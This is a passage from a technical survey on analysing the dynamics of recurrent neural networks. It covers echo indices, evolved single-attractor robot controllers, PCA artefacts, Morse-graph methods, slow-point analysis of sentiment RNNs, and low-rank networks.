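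Ceni and colleagues proved that if the input at every step is large enough, a network with a bounded, S-shaped activation function has exactly one stable response, which attracts every state. This happens because a large input pushes each neuron onto the flat part of its activation curve, where the other neurons have little influence on it, so differences between states shrink. For this to hold, every neuron must receive some of the input, and the input channels must not nearly cancel at any neuron. Robot controllers often break these conditions. A light sensor reads close to zero in the dark, and many controllers connect each sensor to only a few neurons.

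If all of a network's neurons receive some input, a finite recording cannot determine its echo index by itself. Ceni and colleagues showed that one can take any input sequence for such a network, leave an arbitrarily long middle stretch unchanged, and make the echo index 1 by replacing the distant past and future with strong inputs. The analyst therefore has to assume something about the inputs before and after the recording, for instance that they stay within the same range.

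### Two responses from 500 neurons

The echo index can briefly describe a network whose phase portrait would be hopeless to draw. Ceni and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons on a context-dependent task. The network receives two continuously varying signals and must copy one of them to its output. Brief pulses on two other channels, about one every hundred steps on each, indicate which signal to copy, and the network must retain the latest instruction until the next pulse. To help with this, an output representing the current context feeds back into the network.

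After training, they removed the pulses, kept the two signals running, and started the network from 100 random states. Every run converged to one of two moving responses, one for each context. In two dimensions, which captured 98% of the variance in the network's activity, each response traced a tangled path that looked unstable. Yet runs from different starting states soon followed the same path.

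This evidence is numerical, and 100 runs from random starting states could have missed a response with a small basin. The two responses account for the network's memory of the context but don't explain how it routes the right signal to the output. Still, "two stable responses" describes what a 500-neuron network does under constantly changing input far more briefly than a family of 500-dimensional portraits would.

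In *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks*, Fadera (2025) studied how much of a driven network's state space its responses occupy, measured by box-counting dimension. This dimension describes how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls get smaller. If a network has the echo state property and its inputs come from a smooth system with a few variables, the set of all its responses has a dimension no greater than that of the set of states the input system visits. This bound does not depend on the number of neurons, so a thousand neurons driven by a three-variable weather model would end up on a set of at most three dimensions.

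If the input can follow any sequence, however, the responses fill a region with as many dimensions as the network has neurons, under fairly general conditions. Fadera's simulations roughly matched this, with estimated dimensions of 4.4, 9.1 and 13.3 for networks of 5, 10 and 15 neurons. For networks receiving input from two well-known chaotic systems, the low-dimensional bound failed in most settings with strong internal connections. Fadera suggests these networks may have lost the echo state property.

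So the variety of the input can matter more than the size of the network. But the low-dimensional bound assumes that the network does not affect the system that produces its input, and a robot's movements change what its sensors pick up.

### Controllers with a single basin

In *Monostable controllers for adaptive behaviour*, Buckley, Fine and colleagues evolved networks that were allowed only one attractor, to test the natural expectation that a robot with two ways of behaving has a network with two.

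Their simulated agent has one light sensor and two motors, cannot reverse, and has to approach a series of lights. From time to time the sensor moves between the front and back of the body, without any signal to the network. Steering that works with the sensor at the front fails when it is at the back, so the agent has to detect the change from its own poor performance and behave differently. None of 70 evolutionary runs with feedforward networks, which have no loops and no memory, got beyond the first stage, in which the sensor stays at the front.

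Buckley and colleagues then evolved CTRNNs with four neurons. Of 50 runs without restrictions, three succeeded, and all three networks had two stable equilibria. As expected, when the experimenters cut off the sensory input partway through a trial, the network settled at one equilibrium if the sensor was at the front and at the other if it was at the back.

In another 50 runs, they set every bias to zero, which guarantees an equilibrium with every neuron at zero, and rejected any network in which that equilibrium was unstable. This test does not rule out other attractors, so they also checked the finished networks by simulation. Two of the 50 runs succeeded. Without input, each of the two networks always settled at the same point, and each had a single attractor under every constant input they tested across the range that the agent encountered. Yet these agents also behaved in two distinct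 ways, one for each sensor position.

The difference comes from feedback through the environment. After the sensor moves, the agent's usual steering produces an unusual pattern of light, which pushes the network into another part of its single basin of attraction. There the network makes the agent move differently, and the new movement produces the input that keeps the network in that region. Slow neurons may also help. Time constants could evolve to values from 1 to about 148 time units, while each trial lasted 40 to 60, so a slow neuron could carry information from one trial to the next without a second attractor.

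A complete list of limit sets for every frozen input would contain one equilibrium per input and would not include the two behaviours. This is strong evidence against the premise that explaining a network means listing its attractors. It is weaker evidence against phase portraits, because a full portrait also shows how the state moves towards the equilibrium, which is where the two behaviours differ. The evidence comes from two successful networks, so it shows only that such controllers are possible.

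Buckley and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten neurons and added a third type of network, which had zero biases but no stability requirement. Converting their percentages to numbers of runs gives:

| Ten-neuron networks, 50 runs each | Successful | Stayed in one basin while behaving | Had only one attractor without input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Zero biases | 22 | 12 | 1 |
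| Zero biases and stable equilibrium | 30 | 27 | 24 |

Half of the successful unrestricted networks stayed in one basin throughout the test, whereas none of the three with four neurons did. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the advantage of having several attractors may depend on network size. They also observe that researchers rarely use large CTRNNs for this kind of task, partly because they take so much computation to simulate and partly because of the "analytic challenge" of understanding them. If the trend continued, larger evolved networks might have fewer attractors to list than their size suggests, but the lists would explain less of the networks' behavior, though two sizes and one task are not enough to establish this.

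Some tasks may be what they call "attractor hungry". An agent that must remember something indefinitely, with nothing in its surroundings to remind it, needs a state that lasts by itself. A network with a single equilibrium eventually loses the information unless its input keeps restoring it.

### Adding the body and the world

One response is to include in the equations whatever in the world changes the input. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, treats an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems that together produce the agent's behavior. Nothing outside drives the combined system, so it is autonomous and has an ordinary phase portrait.

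This works for the pulse example. Suppose a lamp travels round a circular track at constant speed, and the neuron's net input is −2 while the lamp is in front of the sensor and −3 otherwise. The state now consists of the neuron's output and the lamp's position, and the two equations never change. If the track is long and the lamp passes quickly, the system has two stable cycles, one with the neuron's output low and one with it high. If the lamp takes more than about 3.1 time constants to pass, only the high cycle remains. The loss of the low cycle, an effect missing from the frozen portraits, is now an ordinary bifurcation with the lamp's speed as the parameter.

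Including the lamp's position adds one state variable. With one neuron, the portrait still fits on a page. A simple environment also adds few variables, as in Beer's circle-catching agent, where two positions are enough. But each moving object adds its own variables, and so do a body's joints and motor delays. Time itself can always be added as a variable, as *Nonautonomous systems* points out, and it adds only one dimension. This helps little, because time never stops or returns to an earlier value, so the enlarged system has no equilibria or cycles to list. Adding the lamp's position worked better because the lamp repeatedly returns to the same positions.

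The reply also requires equations for the environment. *The dynamics of perception and action* gives examples where these exist, including bouncing a ball on a racquet, balancing an object and braking a vehicle. It describes attractors of the combined system as corresponding to stable ways of doing the task, and bifurcations as corresponding to switches between behaviors. Agmon, in *Action Switching in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, takes a similar view of an evolved agent with several actions. In a simulation, the experimenter wrote the environment's equations and can add them to the network's. Nobody has such equations for a robot in a busy street, or for a language model that responds to whatever people type.

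Replaying a recording of the robot's sensor readings to the network is a poor substitute, because it shows only how the network responds to that one history. When the robot is running, a different response would move it differently and change the readings that follow. The two behaviours of Buckley and colleagues' single-basin agents depend on this feedback.

Even when the whole system has a phase portrait, finding out what the network contributes means separating it from the rest, which makes it a system with changing input again. Beer has done more than most to promote the whole-system approach. In *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer treats the entire system of brain, body and environment as the proper unit of analysis, but says that understanding it still means dealing with the "non-autonomous character of coupled dynamical systems".

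## What is lost when the flow cannot be drawn

A phase portrait of two neurons is useful because trajectories in a plane cannot cross, so a few curves determine where all the others go. For example, with two unconnected copies of the switch with self-weight 6 and net input −3, the two lines where one output equals 0.50 divide the square of possible states into quarters, and every state inside a quarter goes to the attractor in that quarter. When the neurons are connected, the equilibria, the cycles and the trajectories that enter and leave each saddle still determine the overall layout.

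In three dimensions, a few drawn trajectories no longer confine the rest, and flattening the flow onto a page causes further trouble.

### What a projection hides

Suppose a network has three of these switches, A, B and H. The only connection between them runs from H to A, with a weight of 1. An analyst plots the outputs of A and B but not H.

When H is off, its output of 0.07 barely affects A, and A's output falls from 0.40. When H is on, it raises A's net input to about −2.07, and A's output rises from 0.40. B's output rises from 0.60 in both cases. On the plot, two trajectories therefore cross at (0.40, 0.60), one heading to the upper left and the other to the upper right. They are far apart in the full state space, because H is near 0 on one and near 1 on the other.

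The plot also hides a basin boundary. When H is on, A switches on from any starting output, but when H is off, A switches on only if its output starts above about 0.465. Each plotted point stands for many states, which can lie on both sides of this boundary. Some attractors also nearly overlap in the plot. Four of the network's six stable equilibria form two pairs that differ mainly in H, and the plotted points in each pair are only 0.04 apart.

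*Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) gives the simple example of a hollow sphere flattened onto a plane. The top and bottom fuse, and the empty space inside disappears. Beer's three-variable plot of the circle-catching agent leaves out 13 variables, so it could also merge separate states and hide the gaps between them.

### Letting the data choose the axes

With hundreds of neurons, there are too many pairs of axes to try, so researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) to choose the axes. They record the outputs at many moments, subtract each neuron's average, and compute the covariance matrix, which measures how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. Its eigenvectors are the principal components. The first is the direction in which the activity varies most, and each later one is the direction with the most remaining variance at right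 angles to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along component k.

Two numbers summarise the result:

variance explained by the first two components = (λ₁ + λ₂)/Σλₖ

participation ratio = (Σλₖ)²/Σλₖ²

The participation ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and N if the variance is spread equally across N directions. For variances of 8, 1 and 1, the first component explains 80% of it and the participation ratio is about 1.5.

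A direction with little variance can still strongly affect the network's behavior. Suppose the analyst records the three-switch network during one run, after H has settled. H's output stays constant, so two components explain 100% of the variance, and the plot omits the neuron that determines which states A can reach.

Variance can also mislead in less extreme cases. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) points out that PCA can miss a plane in which activity rotates if the variance in that plane is low, and introduces a method that searches for directed circulation instead. But Dyer and Kording (2023) note in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* that jPCA, an older method that searches for rotation, can find rotations that do not exist. They also show three sets of points with identical principal components: a single cloud, a mixture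 of clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

### Recorded trajectories and the rule behind them

A PCA plot of recorded activity shows where the network went, whereas a phase portrait shows where it would go from any state. The two differ most for states the network has not visited, including those an unusual disturbance might push it into.

Anyone who has the network's equations can add arrows showing the flow to the plot, but must choose values for the variables that the plot leaves out. Holding them at their averages, which seems natural, can hide stable equilibria. If H is on in half the recorded runs, its average output is 0.50, which puts A's net input at −2.5. That is above the range with two stable states, so the arrows show A switching on from every starting point. The real network has two stable equilibria in which A is off, and neither appears in the plot.

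*From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a primer on recordings of human brain activity, advises researchers to distinguish the dimensions used for display from those used for inference. It also recommends checking trajectories against null models, which are simulated data without the supposed structure, or against data held back from the analysis. Analysts can check an artificial network more directly by starting the full network on either side of a supposed boundary and observing how it behaves.

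### Smooth curves from random data

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that a random walk can look orderly when plotted. They simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Each step adds a random displacement to the current position, so the walk has no attractor and no preferred direction. Yet its position traced half a cosine wave along the first principal component and a full cosine wave along the second. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola.

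This happens because the PCA of a trajectory depends only on the inner products between its positions at different times. In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, random steps are almost at right angles to one another, so the inner product of two positions depends only on how many steps they share. This removes nearly all the randomness, so every long walk of this kind gives the same curves.

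Component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The first twelve together explain about 95%. The participation ratio calculated from these shares approaches 2.5 as the walk gets longer. By either measure, the walk looks almost two-dimensional, even though it takes a new direction at every step.

The proof assumes many more dimensions than steps, so it does not apply to fourteen neurons recorded for thousands of steps and is more relevant to large networks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks with a pull towards a centre, which resemble the activity of a large network that noise keeps pushing away from a stable equilibrium. When the pull removed 0.01% of the distance to the centre at each step, 1,000 steps gave nearly the same curves as walks without a pull. At 10% per step, the curves were unrecognisable. A recording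 should therefore last much longer than the network takes to recover from a disturbance.

They then compared these walks with the training of ResNet-50-v2, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters. Midway through training, the path of its parameters strongly resembled a random walk, except that the first component explained more of the variance. This finding concerns how parameters move during training, so it does not show that plots of network activity are usually artefacts.

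Smoothness can produce similar curves. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), the paper Dyer and Kording were commenting on, Shinn found wave-shaped components in data without oscillations. Smoothness in time or space was enough to produce them, as were slightly shifted copies of the same signal.

Suppose a neuron's output makes one smooth bump per trial, sometimes a little early or late. Subtracting the average bump leaves roughly the size of the shift multiplied by the slope of the bump, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Larger shifts also add a smaller term, proportional to the bump's curvature, which changes sign twice. PCA returns these two shapes as its first two components, which look like a slow wave and a faster one.

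*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) says that in phantom oscillations, each principal component usually has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper uses this pattern to defend a PCA plot from a network trained on nuclear physics data. The plot separates elements with even numbers of protons from those with odd numbers, which we would not expect from smoothness alone.

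*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) interprets turning points in its PCA plots of training only because a separate measure, the models' error on unfamiliar data, showed matching trends. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* warns against dismissing curves in such plots too quickly. If a process does develop in stages, the turning point tends to mark the midpoint. But the curve alone cannot show whether the process developed in stages.

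### Replacing the picture with a graph

Another approach builds a finite summary that covers every state instead of drawing the flow. The software DSGRN (Dynamic Signatures Generated by Regulatory Networks) does this for networks of genes that switch one another on and off. *Combinatorial Representation of Parameter Space for Switching Networks* (Cummins, Gedeon and colleagues, 2015) sets out the method. *Global analysis of regulatory network dynamics* (Kepley, Mischaikow and Queirolo, 2022) illustrates it with a "toggle switch", in which two genes repress each other.

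Each gene's level decays at a constant rate and rises through production. Production is high while the other gene's level is below a threshold and low while it is above. The network has eight parameters: a decay rate for each gene, and a low production rate, a high production rate and a threshold for each connection. Suppose the decay rates and thresholds are all 1 and production is either 0.5 or 1.5.

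The two thresholds divide the plane of possible states into four cells. Production is constant within a cell, so each gene's level moves toward its production rate divided by its decay rate. When both genes are low, both levels move toward 1.5, and the state soon enters a cell where only one gene is high. When both are high, both levels move toward 0.5, and the state again enters one of those two cells. When gene 1 is high and gene 2 is low, their levels move toward 1.5 and 0.5 respectively, so the state stays in that cell. The same happens with the genes swapped when gene 2 is high and gene 1 is low.

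The program records these moves as arrows between cells, with a loop on any cell where the state can stay. It then groups cells that lead to one another and keeps only groups with at least one arrow inside them. These groups are the nodes of the Morse graph, and the graph's arrows show which groups can lead to which others. Nodes with no outgoing arrows represent attractors, and here there are two. Kepley and colleagues' Morse graph for this case also has a third node, which represents the set that separates the two basins.

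The exact numbers hardly matter. The arrows depend only on whether each gene's two target levels are both above the threshold, on either side of it, or both below it. That makes three possibilities per gene and nine regions in total, which cover the whole eight-dimensional parameter space apart from the boundaries between them:

| | Gene 2's targets both above | Gene 2's targets on either side | Gene 2's targets both below |
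|---|---|---|---|
| **Gene 1's targets both above** | Both high | Only 1 high | Only 1 high |
| **Gene 1's targets on either side** | Only 2 high | Two attractors: only 1 high, or only 2 high | Only 1 high |
| **Gene 1's targets both below** | Only 2 high | Only 2 high | Both low |

Leaving the central region removes an attractor, so its boundaries are natural places to look for saddle-node bifurcations. These locations are only educated guesses, because the method treats each gene's response as a sudden step, and its results are certain to match those of smooth equations only when the response is steep enough. Kepley and colleagues measure steepness by an exponent, which is typically 5 or less in biochemical models. In a three-gene ring that Cummins and colleagues simulated, the predicted oscillation appeared only when the exponent exceeded 8. But Kepley and colleagues tested the guesses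 statistically on the toggle switch and on a model with six variables and 54 parameters, and found them a useful guide to where several stable states exist.

DSGRN does not apply directly to CTRNNs. Their activation curves rise gradually, and each neuron applies its curve to the sum of its inputs, whereas DSGRN gives every connection its own threshold.

### How many regions there are

The number of regions for a network is the product of the numbers for its nodes, and each node's number rises steeply as it gains connections.

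| Network | Nodes | Connections | Parameters | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle switch | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Ring of three genes | 3 | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| The same ring with one more connection | 3 | 4 | 15 | 216 |
| Network around the protein p53 | 5 | 8 | 29 | 803,520 |

Dense networks have far more parameter regions. If every node excites itself and connects to every other node, and inputs add up, Cummins and colleagues' single-node counts imply 1,600 regions for two nodes and about 76 billion for three. Evolved controllers are often this densely connected, so a full DSGRN analysis would become impractical at about the network size where Haschke and Steil stopped drawing bifurcation surfaces.

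An analyst who already knows the parameters needs the graph of cells for only one region. That graph has about 108 cells for the p53 network, but about 3 × 10¹⁶ for a fully connected network of fourteen nodes.

Cummins and colleagues considered 803,520 regions too many to draw, so they stored the Morse graphs in a searchable database, which took 37 seconds to build on a laptop. A search for stable oscillations in which all five levels cross their thresholds returned 6,904 regions. The software can draw state space for a chosen region, but *Asynchronous Boolean models coarsely sample continuous dynamics of regulatory networks* (2026) notes that it plots a two-dimensional projection when there are more than two variables.

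The list of regions can be described briefly as the product of five smaller lists, with 12, 6, 310, 12 and 3 entries, and a person could read all 343 entries. But reading them would not reveal the behaviour in each region, which depends on how the five entries combine.

### Must a person be able to take it in?

Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can follow it as a whole and see why it holds. Mathematicians argued over whether proofs must be surveyable after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked more cases than anyone could check by hand. The same question arises for explanations of networks. The single-neuron chart is surveyable and the p53 database is not, although we can use both to find out what happens when parameters change.

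Those who want an explanation they can take in as a whole can point out that people can use a database to answer only the questions they think to ask. The p53 search found oscillations because biologists were already interested in them. Correct answers also aren't enough for understanding. A copy of a network, run as a simulation, correctly predicts what the network will do from any given state but doesn't explain why. Dyer and Kording observe that "prediction is much easier than interpretation".

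But readable pictures have often been misleading. The parabola from a random walk is easy to understand but does not help predict where the walk will go next. Some systems may also have no description that is both short and accurate, so insisting on a short one would mean accepting a false one. Dyer and Kording discuss the "radical alternative" of giving up the search for simple explanations of complex data (citing Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) and building large predictive models instead. They do not endorse it, since such models are not interpretable either.

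The objection about copies is good, but it applies more strongly to large predictive models than to Morse graphs. A simulation covers one starting state and one set of parameters, while a Morse graph covers every state throughout a region of parameter space. A guaranteed answer would be enough to settle whether a robot's controller has any attractor in which the robot never stops, even if nobody could read the description behind it. But a theory of how agents tell circles from diamonds has to be readable, because researchers need to apply its ideas to agents nobody has analysed yet.

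For most large evolved networks, though, even computer analysis does not give a provably complete description of the flow, and displaying the results better would not provide one.

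## Slow points, low-rank structure and averages over large networks

Researchers rarely attempt the whole phase portrait of a recurrent network with hundreds of units. Instead, they use a reduced description, a smaller model or summary that keeps the part of the dynamics they think explains the behaviour. Some focus on the few states where the network's activity barely changes. Others rely on simple structure in the connections, or on the statistics of random connections.

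Nearly all the successes have been with networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the error on a task. Evolution works differently, so evolved networks may not be as easy to reduce.

### Finding where a network almost stops

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for equilibria into a minimisation problem. If the network obeys dx/dt = F(x), where x lists its N state variables, they define

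q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The analyst runs the network on its task and picks some of the states it visits. From each one, a program adjusts the state until q stops falling. Like other root-finding methods, this search can end at a saddle as well as at an attractor.

The search can also end at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. For example, when the single neuron with self-weight 6 has a net input of −2.5, its low equilibrium has vanished, so a list of equilibria would contain only the high state. But the speed still has a minimum at an output of about 0.20, where the output rises by only 0.014 per time constant. This slow point is why a pulse to −2.5 needs 14.6 time constants to switch the neuron on.

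Near a slow point x*, the network is approximately linear. If δ is the distance from x* and J is the Jacobian there, then

dδ/dt ≈ F(x*) + Jδ

The approximation is good where Jδ is larger than both F(x*) and the curvature terms the formula drops. The eigenvalues of J then describe the motion nearby, as they do at an equilibrium. The network can store a number along a direction whose eigenvalue is near zero, because a push along it fades or grows only slowly. The imaginary part of a complex pair of eigenvalues gives the frequency at which the state rotates.

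Sussillo and Barak's largest example was a network of 1,000 neurons that stored three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by pulses on its own input channel. Searching from 600 states the network had visited, they found 26 equilibria. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions. To test whether the network used the saddles, they gave it increasingly large pulses. The state passed closer and closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the next memory.

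Their second network had 200 neurons and produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input setting the frequency. For each frequency, they found an equilibrium in the middle of the cycle with two unstable directions, and the imaginary part of its eigenvalues closely matched the frequency. The state never came near these equilibria while the network was running, so an equilibrium can explain motion that stays well away from it.

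### A line that counts words

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. Their networks read a review one word at a time and judge whether it is positive or negative. One design was a plain ("vanilla") recurrent network, and the others (the UGRNN, GRU and LSTM) have gates that control how much of the old state to keep. The training data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The paper gives no hidden-layer sizes, so its networks are hard to compare with others by size.

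With the input set to zero, they found about 500 approximate equilibria in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, lying along a curve that ran in the direction of the output weights. The network updates once per word, and each update multiplies a disturbance by an eigenvalue λ, so the disturbance fades with a time constant of 1/|ln|λ|| words. This is about 1,000 words for an eigenvalue of 0.999 and about nine for 0.9.

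The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. A Yelp review averages about 175 words, so little besides the position along the curve persists from the first word to the last. "Amazing" moves the state one way along the curve, "horrible" moves it the other way, and neutral words barely move it, so the position is a running count of positive against negative words. A line of resting states like this is called a line attractor.

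The accuracies show how much the count explains. A bag-of-words model adds up a fixed score for each word and ignores word order, which is close to what the line does.

| Test accuracy | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

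The bag-of-words model beat all four networks on IMDB, but the gated networks beat it by about two points on Yelp, so they must do something besides counting words.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed a GRU's response to the next word. Words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state sideways off the line, and it drifts back over five to ten words. Until then, the words that follow have a different effect. After "not", for example, negative words move the state less far in the negative direction, or even move it in the positive direction.

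The sideways movements lie outside the first two principal components, so the usual plot of the line hides them. They matter despite their low variance. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed them at every step, the network could no longer process context but still counted. They then added terms for modifier words, and for the start and end of the review, to a bag-of-words model, which raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the GRU.

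This is about as good as reduced descriptions get, because the final model is short enough to read and closes about 90% of the gap. The line alone was a correct but incomplete explanation, and comparing its accuracy with the network's showed that something was missing.

### Missing points and frozen input

Slow-point searches are not guaranteed to find every equilibrium, and the search of Sussillo and Barak's memory network provably missed some. The counting rule for CTRNNs applies to this network too, because far from the origin the flow always points inwards. Unless an equilibrium sits exactly at a bifurcation, those with an even number of unstable directions must outnumber those with an odd number by one. The search found ten of the even kind and sixteen of the odd kind, so it missed at least seven equilibria.

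The explanation survives, because the search started from the states that the network visits during its task.

Small networks also have this problem. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained networks to sort requests into seven intents, such as playing music or checking the weather. They searched for equilibria starting from more than 25,000 states the networks had visited. For a GRU with ten units they list twelve equilibria, but a related theorem requires an odd number. Either the search missed one, or at least one of the twelve is only a slow point.

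Their 16-unit GRU is further evidence that explaining a network takes more than listing its attractors. Its final states formed seven well-separated clusters, one per intent, but the search found only three stable equilibria. The network can answer before its state settles, so each cluster doesn't need its own attractor.

All these searches hold the input fixed, usually at zero. That is reasonable for sentiment, since the average word's input is very close to zero and most words barely change the state, but less so when the input strongly drives the network. Even in the sentiment LSTM, the linear approximation at the nearest equilibrium predicted the next state with an error of about 10%, and the errors accumulated from word to word. Run over whole reviews, the approximation classified them much worse than the LSTM did. Linearity itself was not the cause, since a linear model trained from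 scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM.

Eigenvalues can also fail to show how one part of a network affects another. Suppose x becomes 0.9x + cy at each step and y becomes 0.5y. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5 for any c. If y starts at zero, the trajectory doesn't depend on c either. But disturbing y changes x when c is 1 and not when c is 0. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) uses a similar pair of systems to argue for directly measuring how a disturbance in one place and time spreads to others.

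### Switching between linear models

Even with a list of slow points, the analyst must decide which linear approximation to use at each moment, and choosing the nearest point is a guess. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) made this choice part of the training in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*.

They train a second, smaller network alongside the recurrent one. It takes the current state and returns a point to linearise around. The linear model uses the recurrent network's Jacobian at that point to compute the next state, and the smaller network then returns a new point. Training penalises both models' errors on the task, differences between their states, and movement at the chosen points, which should be equilibria or nearly so.

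On a three-bit memory task with a 100-unit network, the linear model had much less error simulating whole trials than the standard method had predicting a single step. It needs no separate search for slow points, and it works as well for a continuous line of them as for eight separate ones.

The drawback is that the penalties also push the recurrent network towards dynamics that a linear model can follow. This is a good way to build an interpretable network. For an existing evolved controller, an analyst could train only the second network and leave the controller's weights unchanged, but then nothing would make the controller easy to approximate.

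### A line that almost any change destroys

A true line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly zero at every point along the line, or exactly one if the network updates in discrete steps. Almost any change to the weights breaks this condition. This fragility seems especially serious for evolution, which changes weights at random.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, answer it with a theorem, and they illustrate the problem with two neurons that inhibit each other:

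dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither output negative is an equilibrium, so the pair can store any number from 0 to 1. If we weaken the inhibition by 1%, replacing x₂ and x₁ inside the brackets with 0.99x₂ and 0.99x₁, only one equilibrium remains, in the middle. If we strengthen it by 1% instead, the middle equilibrium becomes a saddle, with a stable equilibrium at each end.

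These three networks have different phase portraits. But with the weaker inhibition, the difference between the outputs, which holds the memory, decays with a time constant of 100, while the state returns to the neighbourhood of the line with a time constant of about 0.5. The difference shrinks by only about 1% in one unit of time, so the change in inhibition would be hard to detect in a task that lasts a few units.

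The theorem, which goes back to the mathematician Neil Fenichel, covers the general case. Suppose the equations are smooth, the set of equilibria is bounded, and nearby states approach it at a rate that never falls to zero. Then any small enough change to the equations leaves a surface of the same shape close to the original. This surface still attracts nearby states, and the state drifts along it only slowly. The average memory error after time t is at most t multiplied by the highest drift speed, so if that speed is 0.001, the average error after 50 units of time is at most 0.05.

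Ságodi and colleagues then trained networks of 64, 128 and 256 units to remember an angle. All the solutions had a ring-shaped slow surface. On most rings, stable equilibria alternated with saddles, though some networks had slow cycles instead. The number of equilibria varied a lot but made little difference over the 256 steps of a training trial. Over much longer times, the state drifts to the nearest stable equilibrium, so networks with more of them remembered the angle more accurately.

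*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports similar surfaces in another kind of memory network, with maximum drift speeds of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, across different random starts and network sizes.

This partly weakens the argument from the size of the bifurcation diagram. Many bifurcations near a line attractor rearrange equilibria without changing what happens during the task, so an analyst who knows how long the task lasts can ignore them. However, the theorem does not cover large changes. Ságodi and colleagues also added noise to the network's state during training, which favours surfaces that strongly attract nearby states. Evolution without noise may not produce such surfaces.

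### When the connections have low rank

Slow points reduce a network after the fact. In some networks, the connection matrix itself limits how many dimensions the activity can use. Consider N neurons that share one time constant, which serves as the unit of time:

dx/dt = −x + Jφ(x) + bu(t)

Here xᵢ is the total input to neuron i rather than its output, φ is the activation function, u is an external signal and b lists how strongly each neuron receives it. A matrix has rank one if a column of numbers m and a row of numbers n determine all its entries, so that Jᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ/N. The recurrent input to neuron i is then

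Σⱼ Jᵢⱼφ(xⱼ) = mᵢs, where s = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼφ(xⱼ)

Every neuron receives the same number s, multiplied by its own mᵢ. The connections can therefore push the state only along the direction m, and the signal can push it only along b. Nothing sustains activity in any other direction, so it decays in proportion to e^−t. What remains has the form x = κm + vb, and the N equations become two:

dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼφ(κmⱼ + vbⱼ)

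dv/dt = −v + u

The second equation only smooths the signal, so only the first has feedback. Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and no signal. Let φ be the hyperbolic tangent, let each mⱼ be 1 or −1, and set nⱼ = 2mⱼ. The first equation becomes dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ, which has equilibria at 0 and about ±1.915. A few lines of proof show that this network, with a million connection weights, has exactly three equilibria, two of them stable. If nⱼ = amⱼ instead, the two stable states appear as a increases past 1. The bifurcation depends on this one number, which measures how well m and n match, rather than on a million separate weights.

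A matrix of rank R gives R equations like the one for κ. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) shows that the rank sets the number of dimensions, while dividing the neurons into populations with different statistics shapes the flow within those dimensions. With enough populations, a rank-R network can approximate any R-dimensional system. Low rank doesn't guarantee simple behaviour, because rank three already allows chaos.

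Unlike slow-point analysis, the reduction holds for any signal u(t), however fast it changes. The equation for κ still changes with the input, so there is still no fixed phase portrait, but the problem now has one or two dimensions instead of a thousand.

Finite networks can also depart from the idealised theory. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, a suitable rank-two matrix produces a continuous ring of equilibria. When Ságodi and colleagues simulated finite versions, the state always settled at one of a few stable points on the ring.

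Few networks have a weight matrix of exactly low rank unless someone built them that way, but the change that training makes to the matrix can have low rank. In Sussillo and Barak's 1,000-neuron memory network, training changed only the weights to the three outputs. Because the outputs feed back into the network, this amounts to adding a rank-three matrix to the random connections. Researchers have also fitted low-rank networks to the activity of networks trained without a limit on rank, and used the fitted networks to explain the originals.

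### Motifs that several tasks share

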